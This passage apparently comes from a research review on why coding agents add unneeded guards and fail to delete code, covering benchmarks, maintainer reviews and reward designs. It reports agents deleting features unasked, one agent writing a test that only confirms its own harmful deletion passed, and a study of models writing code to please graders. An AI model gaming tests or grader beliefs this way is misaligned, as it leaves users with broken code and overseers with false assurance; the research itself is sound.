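Despite the net gains, the refiner broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had passed, or 7%, while fixing 121 that had failed. Some of those fixes may have had little to do with length, because the refiner gave a recent model a second try at each task. Even before its training, the same model raised Agentless's total by six. The abstract's largest gain, 42 tasks, comes from a setting that keeps a shortened patch only if it passes the tests, so no solved task can be lost.

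How the refiner was trained mattered more than how much it cut. The researchers first trained it to imitate examples of long patches made short. At that stage it lost 60 to 74 solved tasks on three of the four systems. They then trained it to prefer developers' concise patches to its own longer attempts, after which it cut more on average and lost far fewer tasks. The damage therefore came from cutting the wrong lines. The same difference separates unchecked from checked removals in the invented figures for the path-cleaning example. The result also suggests that a model can learn to cut fairly safely, at least from examples.

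### Longer patches from newer models

In *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured patch size in a way that avoids some of these problems. They compared models on SWE-bench Verified, using the same scaffold for each. They ignored new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python, then divided the length of each passing patch in characters by the length of the developer patch.

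On this measure, the average ratio of a model's patch length to the developer's rose with the model's release date, as did the share of patches more than 1.5 times as long as the developer's. That share was above 15% for every model. Unlike in the comparison of 28 systems, patch length had little relationship with how many tasks a model solved. Some of the relationship in that comparison may have come from differences in scaffolds and from leftover files, which this measure removes or reduces.

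The trend is consistent with outcome rewards teaching models to add code, since AI companies greatly expanded this kind of training over the same period. But the companies also changed the size of the models, the text the models learn from and the examples of good answers they imitate, and any of these changes could make patches longer.

Wang and colleagues also asked two language models to explain why the longer patches were longer, and let them give several reasons for each. Both models cited wordy code in around 60% of these patches and changes beyond the task in 50% to 65%. They cited overly defensive code, such as exception handlers and checks for missing values that the developer did not use, in only 20% to 30%. Even these shares may be too high, because the prompt described the developer patch as optimal and required at least one reason for each patch.

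The risk of breaking something could explain why agents add guards they don't need, but probably not most of the other extra code they write. Avoiding breakage gives a model no obvious reason to write wordy code, and changes beyond the task make breakage more likely.

### Precautions that the task made unnecessary

A guard that the developer left out may still be useful, so comparing an agent's patch with the developer's can't show whether the guard was needed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built 200 pairs of tasks for *ParanoiaEval*, with the two tasks in each pair differing in a single fact. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old expression with a newer Python method. One version of the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, where the method always exists, so a fallback is pointless. The other version contains a note that a separate tool uses a copy of the code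 and still runs on Python 3.8, so a fallback makes sense.

Each of eight models attempted every task three times, using Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model then classified each run by whether it contained a precaution that the fact made unnecessary. Its labels matched human labels on 96.5% of 200 runs. Even when the fact was present, the share of runs with an unneeded precaution ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5.

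Not all of these precautions put guards into the code. Some runs repeated tests, made backups or asked the user to confirm a decision. The published rates group the tasks by why the precaution was unnecessary:

| Why the precaution is unnecessary | Typical excess | Rate without the fact | Rate with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | Guards, fallbacks, locks | 39.2% | 30.2% |
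| Someone or something else handles it | Repeating another system's checks | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has limited the work or checking | Extra test runs, wider scope | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | Backups, confirmations, compatibility code | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Tasks where the failure cannot happen are the closest to a measure of added guards, although a few of them may lead agents to add backups instead. With the fact present, the rate for these tasks ranged from 12.7% to 48.7% across models. Tasks where the user has set a limit are mostly about extra testing.

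The agents did much less extra work when the user had set a limit, but added only slightly fewer guards when the project already ruled out the failure they protected against. This difference doesn't show that the habit of adding guards is harder to change, because the user's limits appear in the instructions, while the facts that make a guard unnecessary are mostly in the project's files, where an agent can overlook them.

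Some tasks where the user has accepted the risk resemble Guard-and-Go. In nine of the 50, the user has asked for a deletion, chosen a replacement for old code or accepted a break in compatibility. Agents that do too much in these tasks typically keep the old code as a fallback or mark it as outdated instead of removing it. There is no separate rate for these nine tasks, and they are too few to give a reliable one.

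Luo, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's rate of unneeded precautions and its success on the tasks, but with only eight models they could easily have missed one. The correlation was 0.55, so if anything the more successful models had higher rates of unneeded precautions.

Runs with an unneeded precaution passed the tests 92.7% of the time, and the overall pass rate implies a rate of about 94.5% for the rest. If training tasks behave similarly, an outcome reward would do little to teach these precautions or to remove them. That fits the weaker account, in which tests merely tolerate additions, better than the account based on the risk of breaking code. But the comparison includes runs whose only unneeded precaution was extra testing, which leaves the graded code unchanged, and it doesn't measure how often deletions would have failed.

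Twenty experienced developers reviewed 800 of the runs that passed the tests, without knowing which model had produced them. On tasks where the failure could not happen, they would have accepted the result unchanged in 45% of reviews when the run contained an unneeded precaution, compared with 78% when it didn't.

### Patches and commits in maintained projects

Project maintainers also reject many patches that pass the tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to judge 296 pull requests written by five models. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and METR did not tell them which pull requests came from AI and which from people. The main analysis counts any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

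To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this baseline, METR found that the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. It estimates that maintainers would decline to merge about half of the patches that pass the tests.

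The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. The last category includes verbosity, bad style and disregard for the project's conventions. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite the review as evidence that maintainers object to verbosity, but the review doesn't count these objections separately, let alone count unneeded guards. It also doesn't distinguish patches that broke other code by adding code from those that broke it by deleting code.

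The models in the review date from 2024 and 2025. Unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, some of the rejected patches resulted from the models' instructions rather than a fixed habit.

Statistics on everyday programming cover far more code but are further removed from the claim. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports an analysis of 623 million code changes by GitClear and GitKraken. GitClear sells code analytics, so it benefits when companies worry about the quality of their code. These are the main changes since the years before AI tools became common:

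| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Removing or updating code untouched for over a year | −74% |
| Moving existing code, a sign of reuse | −70% |
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that hides errors or unexpected inputs | +47% |

The baseline for the first figure is 2023. The figure combines removing old code with updating it, so it doesn't show how much deletion itself has declined. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that AI strongly prefers code that nobody will label as a defect. That is close to the claim about outcome rewards, but commit records don't show how anyone trained a model.

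The share of changes made to old code fell by 74% in GitClear's data, but only a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. If those commits never touched old code and the rest kept changing it at the 2023 rate, the share would have fallen by only about 25%, assuming both kinds of commit are similar in size. The larger drop means that GitClear fails to detect much of the AI use, that programmers working without AI also changed their habits, or that the mix of projects in the data shifted toward newer code.

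## Tasks whose whole answer is a deletion

Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks, to test deletion apart from the rest of a repair. In each task, the model receives one complete file and a short request to remove something from it. The correct answer only removes lines, so the model doesn't have to search a project or write new code.

The tasks come from 79,074 real edits that only deleted lines from Python and JavaScript files. The researchers ranked these edits by file length, number of deleted lines and number of separate places changed. They kept the 200 highest-ranked edits, with at most one file per commit, so the results describe hard deletions rather than ordinary ones. In a typical task, the file has about 1,550 lines, the model must delete 34 of them in four places, and the request is only eight words long.

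GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the comparison, drafted the requests. Another automated check and one of the researchers then confirmed that each request covered the whole deletion and that a reader could find every part of it from the file alone.

### How the scorer treats an edit

The scorer compares the model's edit with the developer's instead of running tests. The model succeeds only if all the target code is gone, the rest of the program keeps its structure, and nothing else that affects behavior has changed. Formatting and ordinary comments don't matter.

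In this invented example, the request is to remove the timing code from `save`:

```python
def load(path):
    start = time.time()
    data = read(path)
    log_time(start)
    return data

def save(path, data):
    start = time.time()
    write(path, data)
    log_time(start)
```

| Model's edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes both timing lines from `save` | Success |
| Deletes only one of them | Incomplete deletion |
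| Turns both into comments | Incomplete deletion |
| Puts both under `if TIMING:` | Incomplete deletion |
| Deletes the identical lines from `load` instead | Incomplete deletion |
| Deletes the timing lines from both functions | Complete deletion, invalid edit |

The scorer records the position of each target line, so a model gets no credit for deleting a copy somewhere else. It also searches for target code that the model has disabled, for example by commenting it out or putting it under a condition that is never true. The last row shows over-deletion, where the model removes the target along with code the request didn't cover.

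Without tests, CanItDelete can't measure break risk. It can show whether models still fail to delete when deletion is the entire job.

### Success and failure in 12 models

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 79.0% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Qwen3-30B came last with 18.0%. Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, these rates understate how well the models handle individual deletions. A model that got each of four places right 94% of the time would solve 78% of tasks.

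Incomplete deletion accounts for 69.8% of all failures and for most of the failures of each of ten models. The exceptions are GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, which more often removed the target and then damaged something else.

The shares that Ebrahimi and colleagues report for each model imply that about a quarter of all failures come from adding code while keeping the target, the equivalent of Guard-and-Go. The paper calls this the dominant kind of failure, but by those shares it is about as common as partial deletion and slightly less common than over-deletion. Weaker models do it much more often. Claude Opus 4.8 did it in about 5 of the 200 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 11, compared with about 50 for Qwen3-235B.

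The two strongest models therefore seldom add code when asked to delete it. On the 34 deletion-heavy repairs, where nobody asked for a removal, they kept the target in 13 of their 42 passing patches.

### Four levels of instruction

Five of the models also attempted the tasks with three further levels of help, each added to the one before. The table combines their results. Technical failures limited Claude Opus 4.8 to 173 tasks, leaving 973 attempts at each level.

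| What the model receives | Success | Incomplete deletion | Complete deletion, invalid edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 601 | 220 | 152 |
| Also an order to delete everything, without guards, comments or other workarounds | 599 | 221 | 153 |
| Also the names of the functions or regions involved | 629 | 199 | 145 |
| Also the exact lines to delete | 788 | 54 | 131 |

Telling the models to delete everything had almost no effect. No model's success rate changed by more than 2.5 percentage points, or five tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. Naming the regions helped a little, and it mainly helped GLM-5.2.

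Giving the exact lines helped every model, by 6.5 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 31.5 points (Qwen3-235B) compared with the plain request. It eliminated about three-quarters of the incomplete deletions but only about a seventh of the invalid edits, so most of the remaining failures came from changing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol still made invalid edits in 16.5% of tasks, about as often as before, even though the prompt also told it to preserve all unmarked text. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 20.5% to 26.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 97.7% of its tasks when given the exact lines.

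### Learned caution or uncertainty about what to delete

If caution learned from failing tests were the only cause of the incomplete deletions, a firm order to delete everything should have prevented many of them, because models do follow some short instructions about how to edit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) asked models doing small repair tasks to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average amount of unnecessary change fell by about a third, and the models solved slightly more of the tasks.

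The order in CanItDelete failed, which suggests that the models often didn't know exactly where the deletion should end. Even a model with no preference for adding code may leave a helper function in or delete too much if it can't tell whether the function belongs to the feature it has to remove.

However, the plain request already asks for a deletion, so the experiment doesn't test whether asking for one matters. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *RepoClean*. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into recent versions, where it made tests fail. The reference solution deletes the reinserted code, on average 257 lines across 16 files. The researchers normally told agents to find and remove obsolete code, but on 40 of the 200 tasks they also tried a general request to get the project working again.

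Deletion recall fell by 28 to 37 percentage points for all three models compared when they got the general request instead of the original instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol deleted 37% of the reinserted lines, down from 70%, but still solved 15% of the tasks. The other two models solved half as many tasks as before, a difference of only four tasks for one and two for the other. Some of the drop in recall may be reasonable, because the tests can pass even if harmless reinserted code stays. The original instruction also described what had gone wrong, so it gave the agents information as well as permission to delete.

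Models delete much more when asked to, as we would expect if they had merely learned to avoid deletion by default. But they still fail when asked, for reasons that firmer wording doesn't fix.

Learned caution could also explain the effect of giving the exact lines. In training on test results, the deletions a model is unsure about probably break tests most often. The model could learn to delete less only when it is unsure, and a list of exact lines would remove both the uncertainty and the reason for caution. Running the four levels on one model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations. If the order to delete everything helped much more after training than before, that would suggest the model had learned caution.

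### When agents delete too much

In Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, models often removed more logging code, which records what a program is doing, than the developer did. Models that were generally reluctant to delete should rarely do this. The study used 387 real changes in which developers had removed logging code. The researchers told agents to remove some logging code from a file, but didn't say which code or how much.

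In 50% to 65% of tasks, the agents removed logging that the developer had kept, and in 39% to 54% they kept logging that the developer had removed. Removing too much was the more common error in seven of the eight combinations of agent and model. Some disagreement is expected when the instructions leave the choice open. When the researchers also supplied the commit message and any developer discussion, the share of tasks in which an agent removed exactly the right logging rose from 26% to 42% in one combination and from 36% to 50% in another. This is consistent with agents often lacking information about what to remove. But log messages seldom affect test results, so a model that had learned to avoid failing tests would have little reason to be cautious about removing them.

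*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) found agents deleting whole features without being asked to. Wynter planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had three Claude models review the changes and fix any problems. In 44 of 125 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the violation by deleting the new feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 31 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13. Wynter's company sells a checker that the study also evaluates, but the agents in these runs didn't use it.

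These deletions are evidence against a general reluctance to delete, but they are compatible with a model that is less likely to delete code when doing so risks breaking something. Little of the existing project would have relied on a file added in the same pull request, so deleting it was unlikely to break an older test. The agents also couldn't run tests, so they couldn't have seen one fail and undone a deletion in response.

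Over-deletion could instead reflect a general tendency to act, which Ebrahimi and colleagues also connect with needless additions. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. They concluded that language models tend to change code even when they should leave it alone.

Deleting the wrong code can also break tests, even when the model is trying to clean up carefully. In RepoClean, 113 of the 200 tasks had tests that passed before the agent began. The seven models made 791 attempts at these tasks and broke at least one test file in 115 of them, or about 15%. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed. It then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone, and the test passed. The benchmark has no matching set of additions, so we can't tell from the 15% whether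 deleting code is riskier than adding it.

Agents do much better when they know what to remove and can test the result. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a system at the delivery company DoorDash that removes old feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Once a flag's setting is permanent, developers can delete the flag and the code for the other setting. An engineer confirms the setting, and the agent's patch must pass the tests before the agent submits it.

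DoorDash reports that engineers accepted 45 of the agent's 50 removals, 14 of them after minor revisions. In the other five, the agent removed most of the obsolete code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls. The company saw no new bugs, though the tests would have stopped many faulty patches before anyone reviewed them. These results are self-reported, but they suggest that a current model can delete code safely when someone has already decided what to delete.

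### Training a model on deletions

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether examples of deletion could change a model's behavior. They trained two copies of a small model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the same coding examples, which totaled 15.9 billion tokens (pieces of text). One copy also trained on 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of the total.

Of these examples, 10,000 were single-file edits written by a stronger model and kept only if they met CanItDelete's criteria. The other 2,821 were records of an agent deleting code across several files, kept only if the result passed a test written for that task. The examples included none of the CanItDelete tasks.

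| Measure | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: complete deletion, invalid edit | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench | 39.3% | 39.1% |

Incomplete deletions fell by 13.9 percentage points as the model learned to delete more, but only about half of that drop became successes. The rest became invalid edits, mostly because the model was still bad at judging where to stop and deleted too much.

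The increase on SWE-bench Verified matters more for the claim about test-based rewards. If deleting better makes a model pass more tests, an outcome reward reinforces better deletion to some extent. Assuming that deletion raised the score, the gain in *f* in the earlier algebra must have been larger than any loss in *s* from over-deletion. The incentive may be weaker for strong models because they have less room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol left deletions incomplete in only a tenth of CanItDelete's tasks, compared with four-fifths for the small model.

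But the deletion examples may have raised the score because the 2,821 agent records also demonstrate how to explore a project, run commands and check a repair. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a larger model on 6,548 successful runs of ordinary repairs raised its score on the same benchmark from about 11% to about 20%, partly because it learned to format its commands properly. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of agent records without the focus on deletion.

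They argue that the gain is specific to deletion, because the score rose most on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks require removing code, and barely changed on CanItEdit and EditBench, which consist of edits requested in plain language. But SWE-bench Verified is also the only one of the three that requires an agent to work through a whole project, so general practice as an agent could produce the same pattern. Checking whether the model deleted more of the old code in the newly solved tasks would help decide between the two explanations.

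Chance variation between test runs is a less likely explanation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified scores have a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues averaged three runs of each model. At 1.5 points per run, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, far less than the observed difference of 5.3 points. However, they did not report the variance of their own runs and trained each version only once, so the difference could still partly reflect luck in training.

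The pilot also used supervised learning, in which a model imitates correct examples. In reinforcement learning, a model must produce a successful deletion itself before the reward can reinforce it. If every task were as hard as the average CanItDelete task, the original model would succeed at least once in a group of eight attempts 42% of the time, and the model trained on deletions would do so 69% of the time. Training on a small set of examples first could therefore make later reinforcement learning on deletion more effective, but the pilot did not test this.

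## What training experiments show about rewards and unneeded additions

Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the examples a model imitated, but to find out whether test results teach a model to add code, researchers have to study the reward itself. Ideally, they would test one model before and after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, using two matched sets of tasks, one where the right fix adds code and one where it removes code. If the risk of breaking something shapes what the model learns, it should get worse at removing code during training, or at least improve less than it does at adding code.

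None of the experiments below separates the two kinds of edit this way. The closest ones compare the size of a model's edits before and after training, or train copies of one model with different rewards.

### Edits that grew when only correctness counted

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models to repair faulty programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. When the reward was for correctness alone, the models repaired more programs as training went on, but their edits grew. Edit cost, the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the length of the faulty program, eventually exceeded 0.6.

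The researchers also trained a copy of each model on the same data for the same number of steps, with a reward that penalized large edits. The first figure in the table is the share of attempts that passed, and the figure in parentheses is the share that passed and changed no more lines than the reference repair.

| Model and language | Before training | Correctness only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
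| 3B, Python | 53.8% (33.7%) | 80.5% (34.3%) | 79.1% (68.0%) |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% (60.7%) | 89.8% (47.4%) | 91.2% (81.6%) |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% (34.1%) | 47.9% (18.6%) | 52.6% (37.4%) |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% (36.7%) | 68.4% (8.5%) | 68.7% (68.1%) |

The share of passing repairs that were no larger than the reference fell from 63–74% before training to 12–53% after training on correctness alone. Newly solved, harder programs can't explain this drop. In Python, the 7B model's pass rate rose by only 3.5 percentage points, while the share of attempts that were both correct and small fell by 13 points.

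An outcome reward can therefore make a model change more code than a repair needs. But this doesn't fit the break-risk account well, because a model that had learned to avoid breaking tests should leave more of the existing code alone. Ke and colleagues instead describe models that overwrite correct code and regenerate large parts of the program. Edit cost also counts insertions, deletions and replacements together, so it doesn't show how much of its increase came from added code.

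Zhu, Lim and Kan examined 530 passing repairs in which five leading models changed far more than the bug required. About 64% of the repairs added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, about 63% rewrote how data moves through the function, and many did both.

Ke and colleagues' tasks also gave the models little reason to preserve old code. Each program was short, came with a description of what it should do, and had no other files depending on it. Rewriting such a program from scratch may pass the tests more reliably than looking for the bug. In a large project, where other code relies on each function's exact behavior, the same reward could favor small additions.

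The training algorithm may contribute too. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues, who found a bias in GRPO that lengthens a model's responses, especially incorrect ones. This bias could produce longer code even if longer code doesn't pass tests more often, but Kadam notes that nobody had directly studied the effect on code quality.

### Guards under different rewards

Zhu, Lim and Kan inserted between one and ten small bugs into each training program and trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to repair them. They then measured how much cognitive complexity the passing repairs added, which is a closer measure of guards. Cognitive complexity resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches and loops. They also measured excess edit distance, which is the share of a function's tokens that the model changed minus the share that the reference repair changes.

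| Reward | Passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit distance only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit distance and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit distance | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The model trained on correctness alone added more than three times as much complexity as the one whose reward combined correctness with edit distance. Surprisingly, adding a complexity penalty to the combined reward led to repairs that added more complexity. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for such small bugs.

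These results show that a penalty on edit size reduces branching, but not that the correctness reward caused the branching, because the comparison doesn't include an untrained model. In a simpler version of the experiment, with one bug per program, the untrained model had an excess edit distance of 0.089 and added 0.425 in complexity, both lower than the figures for the correctness-only reward. But the simpler task may partly explain the difference, since the fully trained model's excess distance was also about half as large there, at 0.024 instead of 0.050. The correctness reward may have increased the number of guards, or the model may have written just as many before training.

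### Why a small edit isn't always the right one

Zhu and colleagues' reward for a passing repair is

r = 0.1 − e

where *e* is the excess edit distance. A failing repair gets −0.2. In a function of about 100 tokens, a passing repair that changes 10 more tokens than the reference earns roughly 0. If the excess is above 0.3, the repair earns less than a failure.

The model kept its general coding ability under this reward, and its smaller edits carried over to real bugs in another language. On single-method Java bugs from Defects4J, the 4B model's pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%, while the complexity its passing repairs added fell from 0.123 to 0.065. Few repairs passed, so these complexity averages come from a small sample. Training the same model to imitate minimal repairs worked much less well on new kinds of bug. It passed 93% of the time on the kinds it had practiced on but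 only 46% on new ones, compared with 80% and 78% for reinforcement learning.

Ke and colleagues use a reward that needs no reference repair. It compares the edit costs of the passing attempts in a group:

penalty = σ((edit cost − group average) / group standard deviation)

reward = 1 − β × penalty

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Failed attempts earn 0. The penalty applies only when enough of the group's attempts pass, so that a model still learning to fix a fault isn't also pushed to keep the fix short.

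Both rewards can favor a guard over a deletion. In the path-cleaning example, suppose the tests accept either approach and all eight attempts in a group pass. Four attempts insert a two-line guard, and four delete the line that drops the slash and adjust the two callers, changing three lines in total. With β at 0.5, each guard gets a reward of 0.87 and each removal gets 0.63. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight attempts 1 and have no effect, so the preference for the guard here comes from the edit penalty. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the rewards would still be 0.87 and 0.63 if the removal took fifty lines.

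Zhu and colleagues' reward can do the same, even though it uses a reference. Suppose the reference deletes 30 tokens from a 100-token function, and a model passes the tests by adding an eight-token guard instead. Copying the reference exactly earns 0.1, but the guard earns about 0.33 because it is a smaller edit than the reference, which makes its excess edit distance negative.

This problem would have been rare in their experiments because most reference repairs were tiny. In the main set of programs that Zhu and colleagues used to compare existing models, half the reference repairs changed a single token. The problem would matter more for repairs like those in SWE-bench where the developer removed a block of code. For these, a penalty on edit size could shorten patches but leave more obsolete code in place.

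Researchers could test this with an existing benchmark. The Python programs that Ke and colleagues used for evaluation include some bugs caused by missing logic and others caused by excess logic. Comparing results on the two groups before and after training would come close to the ideal experiment, at least for single functions.

### Similarity to the developer's patch

A reward can avoid the bias towards small edits by checking whether the model changed the same code as the developer. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a model this way on changes from real software projects, without running any tests. A response in an invalid format earns −1. Any other response earns a similarity score between 0 and 1:

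similarity = 2M / T

Here *M* is the amount of text that the model's patch and the developer patch share, in the same order, and *T* is the combined length of the two patches.

In the Astropy example, the developer patch removes three lines, and a model that removes the same three earns a reward of 1. The invented Guard-and-Go patch removes one of those lines and adds three new ones. If we count only whole changed lines, the developer patch has three, the Guard-and-Go patch has four, and they share one, so the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 4), or about 0.29. The actual reward compares the text in finer detail, so the guard would probably score higher than 0.29, but still less than the deletion.

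Failing tests don't affect this reward, so the risk of breaking something can't discourage a model from deleting code. A deletion that matches the developer's raises the score even if the rest of the patch doesn't work. The reward should therefore teach a model to delete code about as often as developers do in similar situations, though it would also teach any habit developers have of adding code instead of deleting it.

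Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a correct patch scores badly if it solves the problem differently. A patch can also score well even if one essential character is wrong. The researchers tried a stricter reward that counted only exact matches, but the graded version worked better. Exact matches are rare, so the strict reward gives the model little to learn from.

The main results measure how well the trained model solves problems, not what kinds of edits it makes. Comparing its deletion recall with that of a second model, trained from the same starting model but on test results, would help isolate the effect of the tests. If the second model deleted less of the code that developers remove, the difference in reward would be the likely cause.

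### Rewards for quality without tests

Rewarding clean code directly can cause the opposite failure, in which a model removes or omits code that the program needs. A static analyzer checks code for problems such as excessive complexity or poor style without running it, and it finds few faults in a function that does almost nothing. If the reward depends only on the analyzer's output, the easiest way for a model to earn it is to write almost nothing.

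Kadam's review of 628 studies found that optimizing a single automated measure of quality invites exploitation of that measure. In some of its examples, models trained by reinforcement learning produced trivial code. Something similar happens in genetic programming when the penalty on length is too heavy.

In the methods Kadam reviewed that repeatedly send an analyzer's warnings back to a model, the programs stayed correct mainly when the method also required them to pass tests or a similar check. A developer who wants a model to delete more therefore can't simply drop the tests from the reward. The tests still have to check the behavior users need, while another part of the reward favors removing the rest.

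### Extra checks that don't affect the outcome

The rewards discussed so far apply to finished code. Luo, Liu and colleagues studied unneeded precautions that an agent takes while it works. They looked at silent forks, where an agent can do only what the task requires or do something extra, and the chance of success is the same either way. For example, after an agent runs the one test the user asked for and sees it pass, it can submit its work or run the same test again.

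Researchers generated 368 tasks from 34 Python and Go projects. Most asked the agent to run a test and report the result, or to add an entry to a list and then run a test. Some instructions stated exactly how much checking to do, and others left it open. A rule-based program replayed each run and marked any check the task didn't need.

In training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, attempts with unneeded precautions passed 97.8% of the time, and attempts without them passed 96.5% of the time. Because these rates were so close, rewarding the model for passing did very little to encourage or discourage unneeded precautions.

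That doesn't show the same for guards in code, because these forks were almost entirely about extra checks. At 316 of the 317 forks where a successful run first did something unneeded, neither option changed the project's files. The one exception was an edit to a test file before rerunning the test. Choosing between a guard and a deletion does change the code, so the two versions may well differ in how likely they are to pass the tests. If they were equally likely to pass, that would contradict the break-risk claim.

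### Correcting a habit the reward doesn't reach

Luo and colleagues first tried rewarding an attempt only if it passed the tests and contained no unneeded check. After 12 rounds of training, the rate of unneeded checks was no lower. On tasks that left the amount of checking open, every attempt earned the same reward in 71% of the groups of attempts, so the model learned nothing from those groups. In 56% of all groups on these tasks, every attempt contained at least one unneeded check.

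Long tasks make this worse because an attempt earns the reward only if every choice along the way is right. Suppose a model makes each choice correctly 60% of the time. If a task requires one choice, 95% of groups of six attempts will contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts. With four choices, 57% will, and with eight, only 10% will.

The alternative, ForkDPO, finds the first unneeded check in a successful run, goes back to just before it, and has the model generate up to 12 other next steps until one does only what the task requires. Training on this pair of steps then makes the better one more likely relative to the original. A second set of pairs favors running a required check over submitting without it.

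On tasks from projects the model had not trained on, the rate of unneeded checking fell from 70.3% to 58.9%. With the same number of pairs placed at random points in the runs, the rate fell only to 67.7%. A typical run dropped from 143 to 90 seconds, mostly because the model repeated fewer tests, though it ran the whole test suite about as often as before.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The model's rate before training was 59.4% rather than 70.3% in the separate evaluation of the first remedy, and that difference is almost as large as the gain from ForkDPO. The separate evaluation used half as many runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

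The study contains a little evidence about code edits. On tasks that stated how much checking to do, the number of runs that edited more than the instruction asked for rose from 7 to 14 after ForkDPO training. None of the training pairs dealt with such edits. Reducing unneeded checks evidently doesn't guarantee fewer unneeded edits.

In fifteen further tasks, the model was asked to delete an unused script or add a parameter without extra guards. The untrained model added no guards in 34 runs, and neither did the final ForkDPO model. An earlier version, trained only on pairs that discouraged extra checks, added guards in two runs. These numbers are too small to show an effect, and in any case, deleting an unused file is unlikely to break anything.

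The method might work better if applied directly to deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues' 34 SWE-bench tasks come closer to a silent fork in the code itself, because their listed visible tests didn't cover the code targeted for removal. A developer could pair a passing patch that removes the target with one that keeps it, and train the model to prefer the first. The developer would also need pairs in which keeping the code is right. When Luo and colleagues trained only on pairs that discouraged extra checks, the model skipped required work, and the share of runs that did everything asked fell from 99% to 70% on tasks like those used in training.

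### Writing code for the grader

An outcome reward could also encourage guards by teaching a model to predict what the grader will reward and write that. This could happen even if deletions didn't break tests. If a model learned that graders often try strange inputs, it might add a check for every strange input it could predict.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied how strongly such beliefs influence a model. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

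The team trained two copies of each saved version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users or developers who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The team then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If the grader's described preference has more influence than that of the users or developers, the two copies should write different code.

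The measure is a difference in log-odds. Suppose one copy writes defensive code 70% of the time when it believes the grader prefers it, and the other does so 40% of the time when it believes the grader prefers the opposite. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41, so the gap is about 1.25. A gap of zero means neither party's preference has more influence.

The gap in the grader's favor tended to widen as o3's training continued, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to its beliefs about graders in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

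The average covers three features of code: defensive coding, double quotation marks, and comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python), so it doesn't show how much defensive coding contributed to the trend. A wider gap means that a belief about the grader could push later versions of o3 further in either direction, including towards fewer guards. It doesn't mean that later versions wrote more guards by default.

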